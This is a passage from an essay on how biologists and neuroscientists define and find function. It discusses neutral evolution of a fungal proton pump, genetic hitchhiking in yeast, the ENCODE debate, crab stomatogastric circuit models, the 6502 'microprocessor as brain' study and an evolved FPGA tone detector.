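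Finnigan and colleagues found no sign that Vma11 had gained a new function, and they conclude that simple damage is enough to explain the third part. They allow that the change may not have been neutral, since specialisation may have raised fitness. Two of their results are consistent with this. Anc.3-11 restored less growth than each specialised descendant did in its own role, although this may only mean that an ancient protein fits poorly with modern partners. The change at position 15 also improved one ability while destroying the other.

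Growth on a plate is also too crude a measure to reveal a disadvantage of one offspring in 10,000, which by Kimura's formula is enough to decide a mutation's fate in a population of 100,000. So the experiments show that the third part could have arisen without selection favouring it, but they can't rule out that selection helped. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* reports at least eight other duplications that mimic the split between Vma3 and Vma11. One would expect such repetition if the damaging mutations arise easily, but also if specialised parts work slightly better.

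### How dependence builds up

Constructive neutral evolution is the growth of complexity through neutral steps that make parts depend on one another. Brunet, Doolittle and Bielawski (2021), in *The role of purifying selection*, explain it with two proteins, A and B, that happen to stick together. At first the contact holds both proteins in shape but makes no difference to the organism. A mutation that would have made A unstable on its own is now harmless, because B stabilizes A. If the mutation becomes fixed by drift, A then needs B. Mutations in B can make it depend on A in the same way.

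If A already did something useful, the cell ends up depending on a two-protein complex that may work no better than A once did alone. Going back is unlikely because the destabilising mutations would have to revert before the contact could safely disappear, and new ones keep occurring. The pump evolved similarly, except that its surplus capacity came from a duplicated gene.

Brunet and colleagues suspect that much of the spliceosome, a large assembly that cuts unwanted stretches out of RNA copies of genes, arose this way. It probably evolved from stretches of RNA that could cut themselves out, and its many added proteins seem to have made the process no faster or more accurate. They admit that testing this against every adaptive alternative would be an enormous task, and that nobody knows how much of the cell arose neutrally.

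Reconstructed ancestors can also provide evidence against the neutral account. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* contrasts the pump with haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in vertebrate blood. Haemoglobin's ancestors first joined in pairs, which may have been neutral. When the pairs joined into fours, the protein immediately gained useful properties, such as cooperativity, in which binding one oxygen molecule makes it easier to bind the next. Joe Thornton, one of the pump study's senior researchers, also acknowledged that selection explains some complexity. In the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology's *Molecular time travel* (2020), he said that complex eyes evolved because they see better than simple ones, but that molecules can also become more complex through simpler mechanisms.

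### Whether upkeep amounts to a function

An obvious objection to calling the third subunit neutral is that selection now preserves it. A yeast cell that loses Vma11 today has a broken pump, and selection removes its descendants. In the University of Chicago's *Scientists use 'molecular time travel' to recreate evolution of complexity* (2012), Thornton himself said that such complexes were "preserved because they helped our ancestors to survive". If selection has kept Vma11 in place for hundreds of millions of years, then it arguably has a function in the evolutionary sense too.

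Biologists distinguish positive selection, which spreads new, better variants, from purifying selection, which removes new, worse ones. The philosophers Brzović and Šustar proposed in 2020 that a history of purifying selection for an effect is enough to make that effect a function. Brunet and colleagues do not discuss the pump. They accept that selection maintains complexity of this kind, but they object to calling the result a function.

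One of their reasons is that purifying selection is compatible with any account of origins. William Paley, who argued in 1802 that a designer must have made living things, could have agreed that blindness harms an animal. A definition he could accept leaves out what Darwin's theory was supposed to explain.

Their other reason bears more directly on mechanisms. Saying that a part "increases fitness" suggests that organisms improved when they acquired it. A knockout doesn't test this, because it compares today's organism with a mutant missing one part rather than with its simpler ancestor. Every part of a complex can be indispensable even if the complex is no better than, or somewhat worse than, what came before it.

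They would prefer to describe a trait's history as a mixture. To Gould and Vrba's adaptations and exaptations they add "preaptations", which were under no selection before their present use. One example is EDN, a protein in Old World monkeys and apes that digests viral RNA. Its high activity depends on two amino acid changes, at positions 64 and 132. Researchers found that either change alone reduced activity, one by 46 per cent and the other by 21 per cent. So whichever change came first, selection for fighting viruses could not have favoured it. It presumably became fixed by drift, and selection could then have favoured the second. This assumes that activity against RNA was what mattered to fitness at the time.

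The dispute is partly about what counts as a selected-effect function. If preserving a trait is enough, Vma11 has such a function, which explains why fungi still have the protein but not why they came to have it when animals manage with two kinds of part. Brunet and colleagues are right that using a single term can make this difference easy to miss.

### Mutations that travel with others

In drift, a variant spreads without selection. In 1974 John Maynard Smith and John Haigh analysed how selection can also spread a variant that it does not favour. A helpful mutation arises on a single chromosome that already carries other variants. As selection makes the mutation common, the variants near it become common too. Maynard Smith and Haigh called this the hitch-hiking effect.

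Recombination limits hitchhiking. When sexual organisms form eggs or sperm, paired chromosomes exchange segments, and an exchange between two sites can separate the variants there. If the chance of this is c per generation, the probability that a line of descent goes t generations without such an exchange is (1 − c)^t. Suppose a helpful mutation takes 400 generations to spread. If a neutral variant is so close to the mutation that c is 0.0001, this probability is 96 per cent, and the variant will usually spread with it. For a more distant variant, with c at 0.01, the probability is under 2 per cent. Stronger selection shortens t, so a longer stretch of chromosome spreads with the mutation.

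Most evolution experiments with microbes involve no recombination. As *How does adaptation sweep through the genome?* points out, the whole genome is then linked, and every mutation in a successful cell spreads with it. Even a harmful mutation can spread if the cell's other mutations are beneficial enough. Payen, Sunshine and colleagues (2016) therefore warn in *High-Throughput Identification of Adaptive Mutations in Experimentally Evolved Yeast Populations* that finding a mutation in an evolved lineage does not prove it was adaptive.

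Lang, Rice and colleagues (2013), in *Pervasive Genetic Hitchhiking and Clonal Interference in 40 Evolving Yeast Populations*, observed this in yeast with one copy of each gene. They grew 14 populations of about a million cells and 26 of about 100,000 in a rich medium for 1,000 generations. They sequenced each population at 12 points, roughly every 80 generations, and found 1,020 mutations that reached a frequency of about 10 per cent or more, of which 253 became fixed.

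The mutations usually appeared, rose and fell in groups, which Lang and colleagues call cohorts, although the genes involved had unrelated functions. Several cohorts often competed in the same population, and helpful mutations could lose. In one population, a mutation in *SPC3* was spreading when a cohort with mutations in *WHI2* and *ROT2* began to displace it. A new mutation in *YUR1* partly rescued the *SPC3* line, which then acquired its own *WHI2* mutation and took over. The rival cohort was wiped out even though both of its named mutations were in genes where mutations appear to help.

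Repeated mutation of the same gene is one clue that the mutations are helpful rather than passengers, because random mutations rarely hit the same gene many times. Lang and colleagues expected about two genes to have three or more mutations by chance, but found 24. Protein-altering mutations became fixed 37 per cent of the time in those 24 genes and 23 per cent of the time in other genes.

One group of these genes is involved in mating, and another restrains a signalling protein called Ras. Many mutations in both groups would have cut short or scrambled the proteins that the genes encode. This suggests that selection favoured losing these genes' functions, so a mutation can be an adaptation because it breaks a part.

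Repetition only identifies likely candidates, so the researchers tested the mutations in one population directly. By generation 545 its members had a 4.3 per cent fitness advantage over their ancestor. Mutations in *GAS1* and *ELO1* had become fixed, and one in *STE12* was approaching fixation. The researchers crossed three of the evolved clones with the ancestor to produce offspring with different combinations of the mutations, then measured the fitness of 80 of them. The *GAS1* and *STE12* mutations increased fitness. The *ELO1* mutation had no effect, and had spread through the population because the cells carrying it also carried beneficial mutations.

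Buskirk, Peace and Lang (2017), in *Hitchhiking and epistasis give rise to cohort dynamics in adapting populations*, extended this to 116 mutations from 11 evolved lineages. They too crossed evolved yeast with its ancestor, this time producing large pools of offspring with random combinations of the mutations, so that they could measure each mutation's effect separately from those of the others in its lineage. Nearly 80 per cent of the mutations had no discernible effect on fitness and fewer than 1 per cent were harmful, so someone who proposed a benefit for every mutation in these genomes would be wrong about four times in five.

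Some of the apparent passengers may have effects too small to measure, but effects that small would not have raised their frequency much in the time available. In a population of 100,000, a single mutant needs an advantage of roughly 1 per cent to take over within 1,000 generations without hitchhiking.

A third of the 31 cohorts contained no identifiable helpful mutation, which is harder to interpret. The sequencing may have missed some, since the methods Lang and colleagues used were poor at detecting extra gene copies and large rearrangements. Mutations can also help jointly. Buskirk and colleagues found two, in *HSL7* and *KEL1*, that arose together and had a greater benefit in combination than their separate effects would suggest, so testing them one at a time would undervalue the pair.

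The 80 per cent figure applies to asexual yeast adapting quickly to laboratory conditions. Recombination would let selection act on each mutation more independently, so the share of passenger mutations could be quite different in wild yeast or in animals.

### How much of the human genome is functional

In 2012 ENCODE (the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements), a large survey of biochemical activity in human DNA, announced that 80.4 per cent of the genome consists of "functional elements". Popular accounts treated this as refuting the idea of "junk DNA", that much of the genome does nothing for the organism. ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it showed certain biochemical activity, such as serving as a template for RNA or binding a protein. It did not test whether losing the stretch would affect a person.

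Dan Graur and colleagues replied in 2013 that these criteria were implausible. Brunet and colleagues, drawing on Graur's critique, note that the cell also replicates all of its DNA, so counting replication as an activity would have made the whole genome functional. Ford Doolittle, who later wrote the 2021 paper with Brunet and Bielawski and so is a party to the dispute, complained that ENCODE's definition came close to counting anything with a causal role as functional. In 2013 he asked what the same survey would find in a species with a much larger genome than ours. If the number of "functional elements" rose with the amount of DNA, either such species would have to be more complex than humans or the survey would be counting many things that biologists do not normally regard as functions. He also allowed that larger genomes might spread the same functions over more DNA.

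ENCODE's figure may not even measure causal-role functions in Cummins's sense, because a protein can bind to a stretch of DNA without affecting anything else in the cell. Brunet and colleagues arrange the possible meanings of "function" as nested sets. The largest set contains every detectable activity. The next contains only activities that affect some larger biological system, the third only those of them that purifying selection maintains, and the smallest only those that positive selection also built.

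The project's defenders answered that a catalogue of biochemical activity is useful for understanding disease, whatever the activity's evolutionary history. In 2014, Pierre-Luc Germain and colleagues proposed interpreting the claim to mean that 80 per cent of the genome is biochemically active and very likely to have a causal role in something that medical researchers study. Brunet and colleagues accept that interpretation for medical purposes. This is a reasonable use for the catalogue, but it doesn't support the claim that made the news, because DNA can play a role in a disease without doing anything for a healthy body.

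Researchers usually test for selection by looking for sequences that have stayed similar across species, which suggests that selection removed harmful changes. Estimates of the functional share of the genome made this way are generally far below 80 per cent. Even this stricter test can only show that selection has maintained a sequence, not how the sequence arose. Vma11 would pass it, although fungi may have acquired their third subunit through mutations that damaged two copies of a protein that had worked well as one.

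## The crab's stomach rhythm: one output from many circuits

Fungi and animals build the same proton pump from different sets of proteins, but members of a single species can also differ in how their bodies do one job. Some of the best evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Neuroscientists can recognise the same neurons in every animal, have mapped the connections between them, and can easily tell whether the output is normal. The ganglion is therefore well suited to functional decomposition, because its function and parts are already known.

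### How the rhythm arises

One circuit in the ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, which moves the muscles where the stomach leads into the hindgut. It has one anterior burster neuron (AB), two pyloric dilators (PD), one lateral pyloric neuron (LP) and five to eight pyloric neurons (PY). They fire bursts in a fixed order, with AB and PD together, then LP, then PY. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) used recordings from 99 lobsters, in which a cycle lasted 1.5 seconds on average, with LP starting 0.8 seconds and PY 1.1 seconds after PD.

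AB bursts by itself, and its electrical connections to the PD neurons make them burst with it. All the chemical connections in the circuit are inhibitory, so when one neuron fires, its targets become less likely to fire. While AB and PD burst, they silence LP and PY. When the burst ends, LP and PY overshoot as they recover, and each fires a burst called a rebound. LP rebounds first, partly because most of its inhibition comes from AB's glutamate, which wears off quickly. PY gets most of its inhibition from PD's acetylcholine, which lasts longer. PY also inhibits LP, which helps end LP's burst. Then AB and PD fire again.

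A functional decomposition of the rhythm would list three sub-tasks: setting the pace, firing after a short delay and firing after a longer one. Each matches an identifiable neuron or group of neurons. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, blocked the glutamate connections with the drug picrotoxin. AB and PD kept bursting, while LP and PY usually fired continuously. So AB and PD set the pace, and the other neurons need inhibition to fire in turn.

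### Twenty million model circuits

This account leaves out how strong each connection is and how many ion channels of each type a neuron has. Ion channels are proteins that let charged particles, such as potassium or calcium ions, cross the cell's membrane. This movement of ions is a current, and conductance measures how easily it flows. Prinz and colleagues asked how precisely an animal has to set its connection strengths and channel numbers to get a normal rhythm.

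In their simulations, the current I through a connection between two neurons was

I = g · s · (V − E).

Here g is the connection's maximum conductance, or strength, s is how far the connection is switched on (from 0 to 1), and V is the receiving neuron's voltage. The connection pulls that neuron towards the voltage E, which is −70 millivolts for glutamate and −80 millivolts for acetylcholine. A strong connection can hold the neuron near E, where it can't fire.

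Prinz and colleagues merged AB and PD into one model neuron and all the PY neurons into another. From an earlier collection of almost 1.7 million model neurons, they picked five versions of AB/PD, five of LP and six of PY that behaved like the real cells in isolation. These versions differed in their mix of eight membrane currents. For example, one AB/PD version had four times the sodium conductance of another. Seven connections linked the neurons, and each could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance). They simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits, which came from 150 combinations of neurons and 135,000 combinations of connection strengths.

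About 20 per cent, or 4,047,375 circuits, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test based on 15 features of the lobster recordings, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. A circuit counted as pyloric only if all 15 fell within two standard deviations of the lobster average. This left 452,516 circuits, 2.2 per cent of the total.

These circuits still included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven connections could have any strength tested. The exception was the connection from LP to PY, which exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the pyloric circuits and is also weak in real animals. Even among circuits that matched a chosen example to within 10 per cent on all 15 features, most connections varied in strength over the full range.

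The strengths of the connections do matter, since nearly 98 per cent of the circuits failed. A connection can have almost any strength, but only if the rest of the circuit suits it. Prinz and colleagues likewise write that the output depends on the correlated values of many conductances. The successful circuits all share the general scheme of pacemaker, inhibition and rebound, so they differ less from one another than do trained networks that solve the same task with different algorithms.

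Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models is a suitable way to find out how real neural circuits are built. Simulations can show that very different circuits would work, but only measurements from animals can show whether development produces more than one kind.

### What differs between real crabs

Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006), in *Variable channel expression in identified single and electrically coupled neurons in different animals*, measured potassium currents in the LP neurons of crabs and counted copies of the messenger RNA that the cell uses to make the channels. Three potassium currents and their messenger RNA varied two- to fourfold from crab to crab. For two of the channel types, neurons with more messenger RNA had a larger current, so the counts reflected a difference in how the neurons worked.

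The two PD neurons in each crab provide a check on measurement error. If the variation came from measurement error, two PD neurons from one crab should differ as much as PD neurons from different crabs. Schulz and colleagues found that the two neurons from one crab had similar amounts of messenger RNA for two channels. One of these carries the H-current, an inward current that switches on when a neuron's voltage is low. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* gives a three- to fourfold range between crabs for this channel, with a close match within each crab.

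Multiple realisability therefore occurs within one species, even among neurons with the same name, position and function. A description of the LP neuron based on average values might not fit any individual crab. However, these measurements don't show that crabs vary as widely as the models, in which connection strengths could differ more than thirtyfold.

### The same rhythm, heated

In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) used heat to test whether the variation between circuits matters if the rhythm is the same. They kept 32 crabs at 7, 11 or 19 °C for at least three weeks, then removed the stomach's nervous system and warmed it in steps from 7 to 31 °C. Between 7 and 23 °C the rhythm sped up about fourfold, but each neuron kept its place in the cycle almost exactly. Someone who knew only the functional description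 could have predicted the order and relative timing of the bursts in any of these animals.

Above 23 °C that description failed, in different ways in different crabs. In one recording at 27 °C, PD and PY kept bursting while LP was nearly silent. In another at the same temperature, PD and LP went silent while PY fired continuously. Some circuits still produced a normal rhythm at 31 °C. The rhythm returned on cooling, so the heat had not simply damaged the neurons. When Tang and colleagues reheated one circuit, it broke down in much the same way as before.

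They argue that circuits with similar conductances should all have failed in roughly the same way, so the variety of failures points to differences that the normal rhythm hides. The recordings fit this argument well, but the statistical support is less consistent. The timing between neurons became significantly more variable from crab to crab for two of the three pairs of neurons in each of the cold-kept and warm-kept groups. The nine crabs kept at 11 °C showed no significant increase for any pair.

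Rinberg and colleagues found similar variety in the pacemaker alone. Of 14 isolated pacemakers, three kept speeding up all the way to 31 °C, seven stopped and four levelled off or slowed down. Some stopped gradually, as their voltage swings shrank, and others stopped abruptly.

Heat can have these effects because it speeds up some processes more than others. Physiologists describe the sensitivity of a process with its Q₁₀, the factor by which its rate R rises when the temperature T rises by 10 °C:

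R(T) = R₀ · Q₁₀^((T − T₀)/10),

where R₀ is the rate at a reference temperature T₀. Suppose two opposing processes balance at 11 °C, one with a Q₁₀ of 1.5 and the other with a Q₁₀ of 3. At 21 °C the second has doubled relative to the first, and at 31 °C it has quadrupled. Rinberg and colleagues built a simple model pacemaker and found that it never stopped if every process had the same Q₁₀. With more realistic, unequal values, it stopped above a critical temperature. Models that behaved very similarly at 11 °C could diverge greatly when hot.

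The rhythm's mechanism may change even while the rhythm stays normal. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* describes 36 model circuits that keep the right timing from 10 to 25 °C. In all of them, the currents' contributions changed with temperature. A current that helped to end a burst at 10 °C might no longer do so at 25 °C, because another had taken over. Deleting a current could therefore have different effects at different temperatures, so ablation at one temperature may not reveal a part's causal-role function at another.

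An experiment on crabs suggests that this holds in animals as well as in models. Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response to Temperature Changes*, blocked the H-current with caesium. Normally LP fires at the same point in the cycle at temperatures from 11 to 21 °C. With the current blocked, LP fired early at 11 °C and earlier still as the temperature rose. The whole rhythm also sped up less with warming, and its Q₁₀ fell from about 1.75 to about 1.35. An experiment at 11 °C alone would have shown the early firing, but not that the current helps keep LP on time as the water warms.

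Crabs of this species experience daily temperature swings between about 8 and 24 °C, according to Rinberg and colleagues, so the functional description works over almost the whole range they usually encounter. This is roughly what one would expect if selection favoured a reliable rhythm but not particular conductances. Beyond that range, predicting what a circuit will do requires knowing about the individual animal's channels.

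### A shared rule behind the different values

One reply is that crabs might differ in their conductances and still share the process that sets them. Goaillard et al. (2009) measured two connections, one current and the activity of six channel genes in individual crabs. All varied considerably, but they were strongly correlated with one another and with features of the circuit's performance. *Conductance Ratios and Cellular Identity* describes a finding in lobsters that the H-current rises and falls with the A-current, an outward potassium current. Because the H-current flows inward, a neuron with more of both may behave much like a neuron with less of both.

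Such correlations plausibly arise because neurons regulate their own activity. Calcium enters a neuron when it is active, so its internal calcium level can indicate how active it is. *Biophysical models of intrinsic homeostasis* (2022) reviews models in which a shared calcium-dependent regulator raises or lowers the levels of several kinds of channel together. The model neuron reaches its target activity without a prescribed level for any channel, and the channel levels stay roughly in proportion.

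Real circuits behave as if something like this happens in them. The ganglion normally receives neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how its neurons respond. When researchers cut off this supply, the rhythm stops and then returns over several days. *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness after prolonged removal of neuromodulators* reports that the rhythm's resistance to temperature changes returns too. Stolting and Beer (2026), in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, point out that recovered circuits often have different conductances than they had before. The animal evidently doesn't restore a fixed set of values, so a description of the regulation captures something that a list of one crab's conductances would leave out.

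The rule can't be the same for all neurons. Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2007), in *Quantitative expression profiling of identified neurons*, found that the constraints on channel genes depend on cell type. It is also unclear what the neurons regulate. The rhythm runs more than twice as fast at 19 °C as at 7 °C, and three weeks in warm water did not bring it back down. Crabs from warm and cold tanks had the same frequency when tested at the same temperature, although the warm-kept ones withstood extreme heat better. This counts against the assumption in many models that the target is related to how fast the neuron bursts. Tang and colleagues speculate that the target is the alternating pattern of bursts.

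That creates a puzzle, because a neuron that monitors only its own average activity has no direct information about the pattern. LP could fire just as much in the wrong place in the cycle. Stolting and Beer investigated when such local regulation would restore the right order anyway. They used artificial evolution to produce 100 simplified three-neuron circuits with the order and timing of the lobster rhythm. They then let the excitability θ of the LP and PD neurons adjust itself. In its simplest form, the rule was

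τ · dθ/dt = B − o,

where o is the neuron's activity, B is its target and τ makes the adjustment slow. A neuron that is too quiet becomes more excitable, and one that is too active becomes less so. For each circuit they evolved five regulators, mainly by varying the targets, and tested them after pushing θ away from its original values.

In 71 circuits, at least one regulator restored the rhythm from every starting point tested. In 26, regulation worked only from some starting points, and in three it never worked. Stolting and Beer attribute the difference to whether average activity happens to indicate firing order. Regulation succeeds if, among all the settings the regulator can reach, the target averages occur only when the neurons fire in the right order. If they also occur with the wrong order, the circuit may settle there instead. In one of the circuits that could not recover, making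 LP more excitable lowered its average activity throughout the region where the rhythm was normal, so each correction made the error worse.

Some of the failures came from the search for regulators. When Stolting and Beer mapped the possible averages directly, they found suitable targets for 80 of the 100 circuits. The models also adjusted only two quantities, whereas a real neuron can adjust many channels and connections, so these proportions don't estimate how often crabs recover. They do show that circuits can all follow the same rule even though only some regain the rhythm. Predicting whether a particular crab will recover would require knowing the rule, its targets and the properties of that crab's circuit that the rule leaves unchanged.

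Some generalisations do hold across circuits with very different conductances. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) built 100 detailed models with similar rhythms and randomly altered their conductances. The models differed in how much change they could withstand, but all were more sensitive to changes in the neurons' own conductances than to changes in the synapses between them. Each model had 27 intrinsic conductances and seven synaptic ones, so the comparison is partly between changing many conductances and changing few.

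## Two chips: one designed, one evolved

Neuroscientists know the crab's stomach circuit unusually well, but they have no blueprint to check their account against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to an old computer processor and compared the results with its known design.

### A processor treated as a brain

The processor was the MOS 6502, which, along with a close variant called the 6507, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari Video Game System. It has 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. The voltage at one terminal controls whether current can flow between the other two. A team called Visual6502 had removed the casing from several chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out how the transistors connect. A simulation based on this wiring tracks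 the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, accurately enough to run the original games.

Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its "behaviours". The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games and had no joystick, so each behaviour was ten seconds of a game starting up without a player.

Engineers explain the 6502 as a machine that repeats one cycle. It reads an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. Small stores called registers hold the numbers in use, an arithmetic unit adds or subtracts them, and the result goes back to a register or to memory. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for eight-digit binary numbers, built partly from one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A one-bit adder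 takes two digits and a carry from the previous column. It outputs a sum of 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and a new carry of 1 if at least two are. Since this functional decomposition matches the chip's parts, a good method should recover at least some of it.

Jonas and Kording first analyzed the wiring, using their own algorithm for finding cell types in brain tissue. It grouped the transistors around three registers by their pattern of connections. The algorithm distinguished transistors that store a value between clock ticks, transistors that mostly invert a signal, and transistors that control traffic between the registers and a shared set of wires. These differences are real, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor and the groups reflect where each one sits in the circuit. But nobody could tell from the groups that the chip carries out instructions.

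Next, Jonas and Kording looked for tuning, as neuroscientists do when they find a neuron that fires most for lines at a certain angle. They plotted how often each transistor had recently switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they display is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the picture changed from one stage of the game to the next.

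They also tested whether transistors switch on together. In a sample of 64, most pairs were only weakly correlated, but large groups switched on together far more often than independent transistors would. Recordings from neurons show the same pattern, which neuroscientists often take as a clue to how the neurons interact. On the chip, the pattern revealed little about how the transistors interact, even though those interactions are very simple.

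Averaging the activity of whole regions produced rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, a test applied to the regional averages, checks whether a region's activity is predicted better from its own past and a second region's past than from its own past alone. If so, the second region may be influencing the first. The test correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, a register that collects results. In *Pitfall*, however, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in *Donkey Kong* it suggested communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

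Dimension reduction did better. It summarises the activity of thousands of components as a mixture of a few shared patterns. Jonas and Kording put the activity of every transistor at every moment into a table X and looked for two smaller tables with

X ≈ W·H,

where W lists how strongly each transistor follows each pattern, H gives the strength of each pattern over time, and no entry is negative. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results. Two of the six followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. A researcher who found these would have learned something true and fairly important about the chip. But Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and neither the clock nor the read–write signal explains what the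 chip does with the numbers it reads.

### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

In their ablation experiment, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors with this effect |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

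The chip was on sale before *Donkey Kong* existed, and nobody designed any of its transistors for that game. Yet if forcing on one of the 186 transistors in the last row stops *Donkey Kong* but not the other two games, a neuroscientist might think they had discovered a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Suppose the damage fixes the carry from a one-bit adder at 0. The adder still gives the right answer whenever the carry should have been 0. A game that doesn't need a carry of 1 before its first frame will start normally, but a game that does may crash. The damage then seems specific to one game, although the transistor does the same job in all of them. Testing a fourth game could entirely change the list of transistors that seem specific to one game. The online course Neuro4ML points out that these transistors might also matter after start-up in the games that started.

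The 1,565 transistors that seemed dispensable can be misread in a similar way. Forcing a transistor on makes no difference if it would have been on throughout the test anyway, and a part of the chip that the games don't use while starting will seem to do nothing. In Cummins's terms, all these transistors could have causal-role functions in adding, storing or decoding. The experiment analysed a different capacity, starting a particular game, and few of its results apply to those functions.

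### Whether the test was fair

An obvious objection is that the games were the wrong behaviours to study. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) argues that *Donkey Kong* is a program, while the chip's own function is general-purpose computing. On this view, damaging a transistor to see what happens to *Donkey Kong* is like damaging someone's brain to see whether they can still play it. It would be more informative to test whether the chip can still add, compare two numbers or retrieve one from memory. A commenter on the post added that when a computer simulates a neural network, the same transistors help to simulate every neuron, so removing a transistor is more like deleting a gene from all the neurons than destroying one neuron.

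This is a good objection to the ablation experiment, and Jonas and Kording largely accept it. They say that ablation would have been more meaningful if the chip had only repeated a single arithmetic operation. But they chose the games partly because neuroscientists face the same difficulty. Even a simple laboratory task involves attention, perception, memory and movement at once. Researchers would also need to know roughly what kind of machine the 6502 is before they knew to test addition. Jonas and Kording remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. A functional decomposition would have helped here if it described the processor rather than the game.

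In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues cite the study as evidence that it is hard to infer the processes behind behaviour by examining the hardware. They recommend breaking behaviour into its component processes first. That might work for an animal whose brain evolved to produce the behaviour. But a careful study of *Donkey Kong* would yield sub-tasks such as moving a barrel or detecting a collision, and the 6502 has no part for either. The parts for these sub-tasks are in the program, which is stored outside the processor.

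Critics also say that brains withstand damage in a way that chips don't. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests that a chip tends either to crash or to run, and contrasts the study with an experiment on young zebrafish by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues. These fish swim to hold their place when moving stripes beneath them imitate a current. The researchers destroyed small groups of neurons with a laser, which usually changed how the fish swam without stopping them. Destroying one area that supposedly helps with swimming made them swim more often.

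Some of that contrast comes from the measurement. Jonas and Kording recorded only whether a first frame appeared, so they could not have noticed a game that ran with a wrong score or a misplaced barrel. Robustness also makes ablation harder to interpret, as in the example of the two kidneys, and a brain can partly reorganise itself after damage. If single ablations are misleading on a brittle chip, the brain's robustness is no reason to expect them to be more informative about a brain.

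A better argument for optimism about brains, from SelfAwarePatterns, is that damage to a particular region very often removes a particular ability. This suggests that the brain's regions match its abilities better than the chip's transistors match its games. Jonas and Kording answer that locating a function is only the beginning of understanding it. They are right, but their own ablations did not locate functions even in this sense, so the comparison probably makes neuroscience look somewhat worse than it is.

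Benster thinks stimulation would do better than ablation. A researcher who set the voltages on one transistor and measured the result would soon learn that it is a switch. The same procedure could then identify gates made of a few transistors, then adders, and so on up to the whole chip. This should work on a 6502, since each level has clear boundaries and a small set of inputs. As Benster says, nobody knows whether a brain is organised this way.

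### A tone detector that nobody designed

The 6502 had a correct decomposition for the methods to find, whatever they missed. But a chip can work without a correct decomposition in the usual terms of electronics. In the 1990s, Thompson used artificial evolution to produce a circuit that distinguishes two tones (*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

The hardware was a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit a computer can rewrite. It has a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell can act as any logic gate with two inputs, or as a selector that passes on one of two signals, and it exchanges signals with its four neighbours. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, specified what each cell did and where its signals came from and went.

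The task was to keep the output at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. The tones were square waves, which jump between high and low, at 1 kHz and 10 kHz. Thompson provided no clock and no timing components outside the chip. A clock would have made the task easy, because the circuit could have counted ticks during each cycle of the tone. A signal crosses one of the chip's cells in less than 5 billionths of a second, whereas even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second per cycle, at least 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

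The first generation consisted of 50 random strings. The computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. The fitness F of the circuit was

F ∝ |k₁ · (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ · (total for the 10 kHz bursts)|.

Because the score used an absolute value, either tone could produce the high output. When the constants k₁ and k₂ were equal, circuits that merely copied their input to their output scored slightly above zero because of small measurement effects, and evolution got stuck on them. Thompson made the constants slightly different so that these circuits scored zero. An earlier scoring method also failed, because it measured only whether the output was above or below a threshold and gave no credit for slight improvements.

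To make the next generation, the computer kept the best string unchanged and bred 49 new ones, with fitter strings more likely to be parents. Seven times in ten it joined part of one parent to part of another. It also flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string. Testing a circuit took five seconds, and the whole run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

The best of the random circuits gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output, with a fast ripple on the high parts. By generation 650, its output stayed high for most of the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz tone, and by generation 1,100 it was almost perfectly steady at 1 kHz. By generation 1,400 this steady response had disappeared, though an engineer might have expected evolution to keep it as half the solution and go on to the other half. The output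 was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with waveforms that Thompson thought a digital designer would find absurd. By generation 2,800 the tones had swapped outputs, and the only remaining fault was a rapid flicker at 10 kHz. The last stray pulses disappeared at around generation 4,100.

Selection depended only on the difference between the two outputs, so the behaviour that looked most like a finished component at generation 1,100 did not last. The circuit therefore did not evolve by acquiring one sub-task after another.

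### Cells with an effect but no connection

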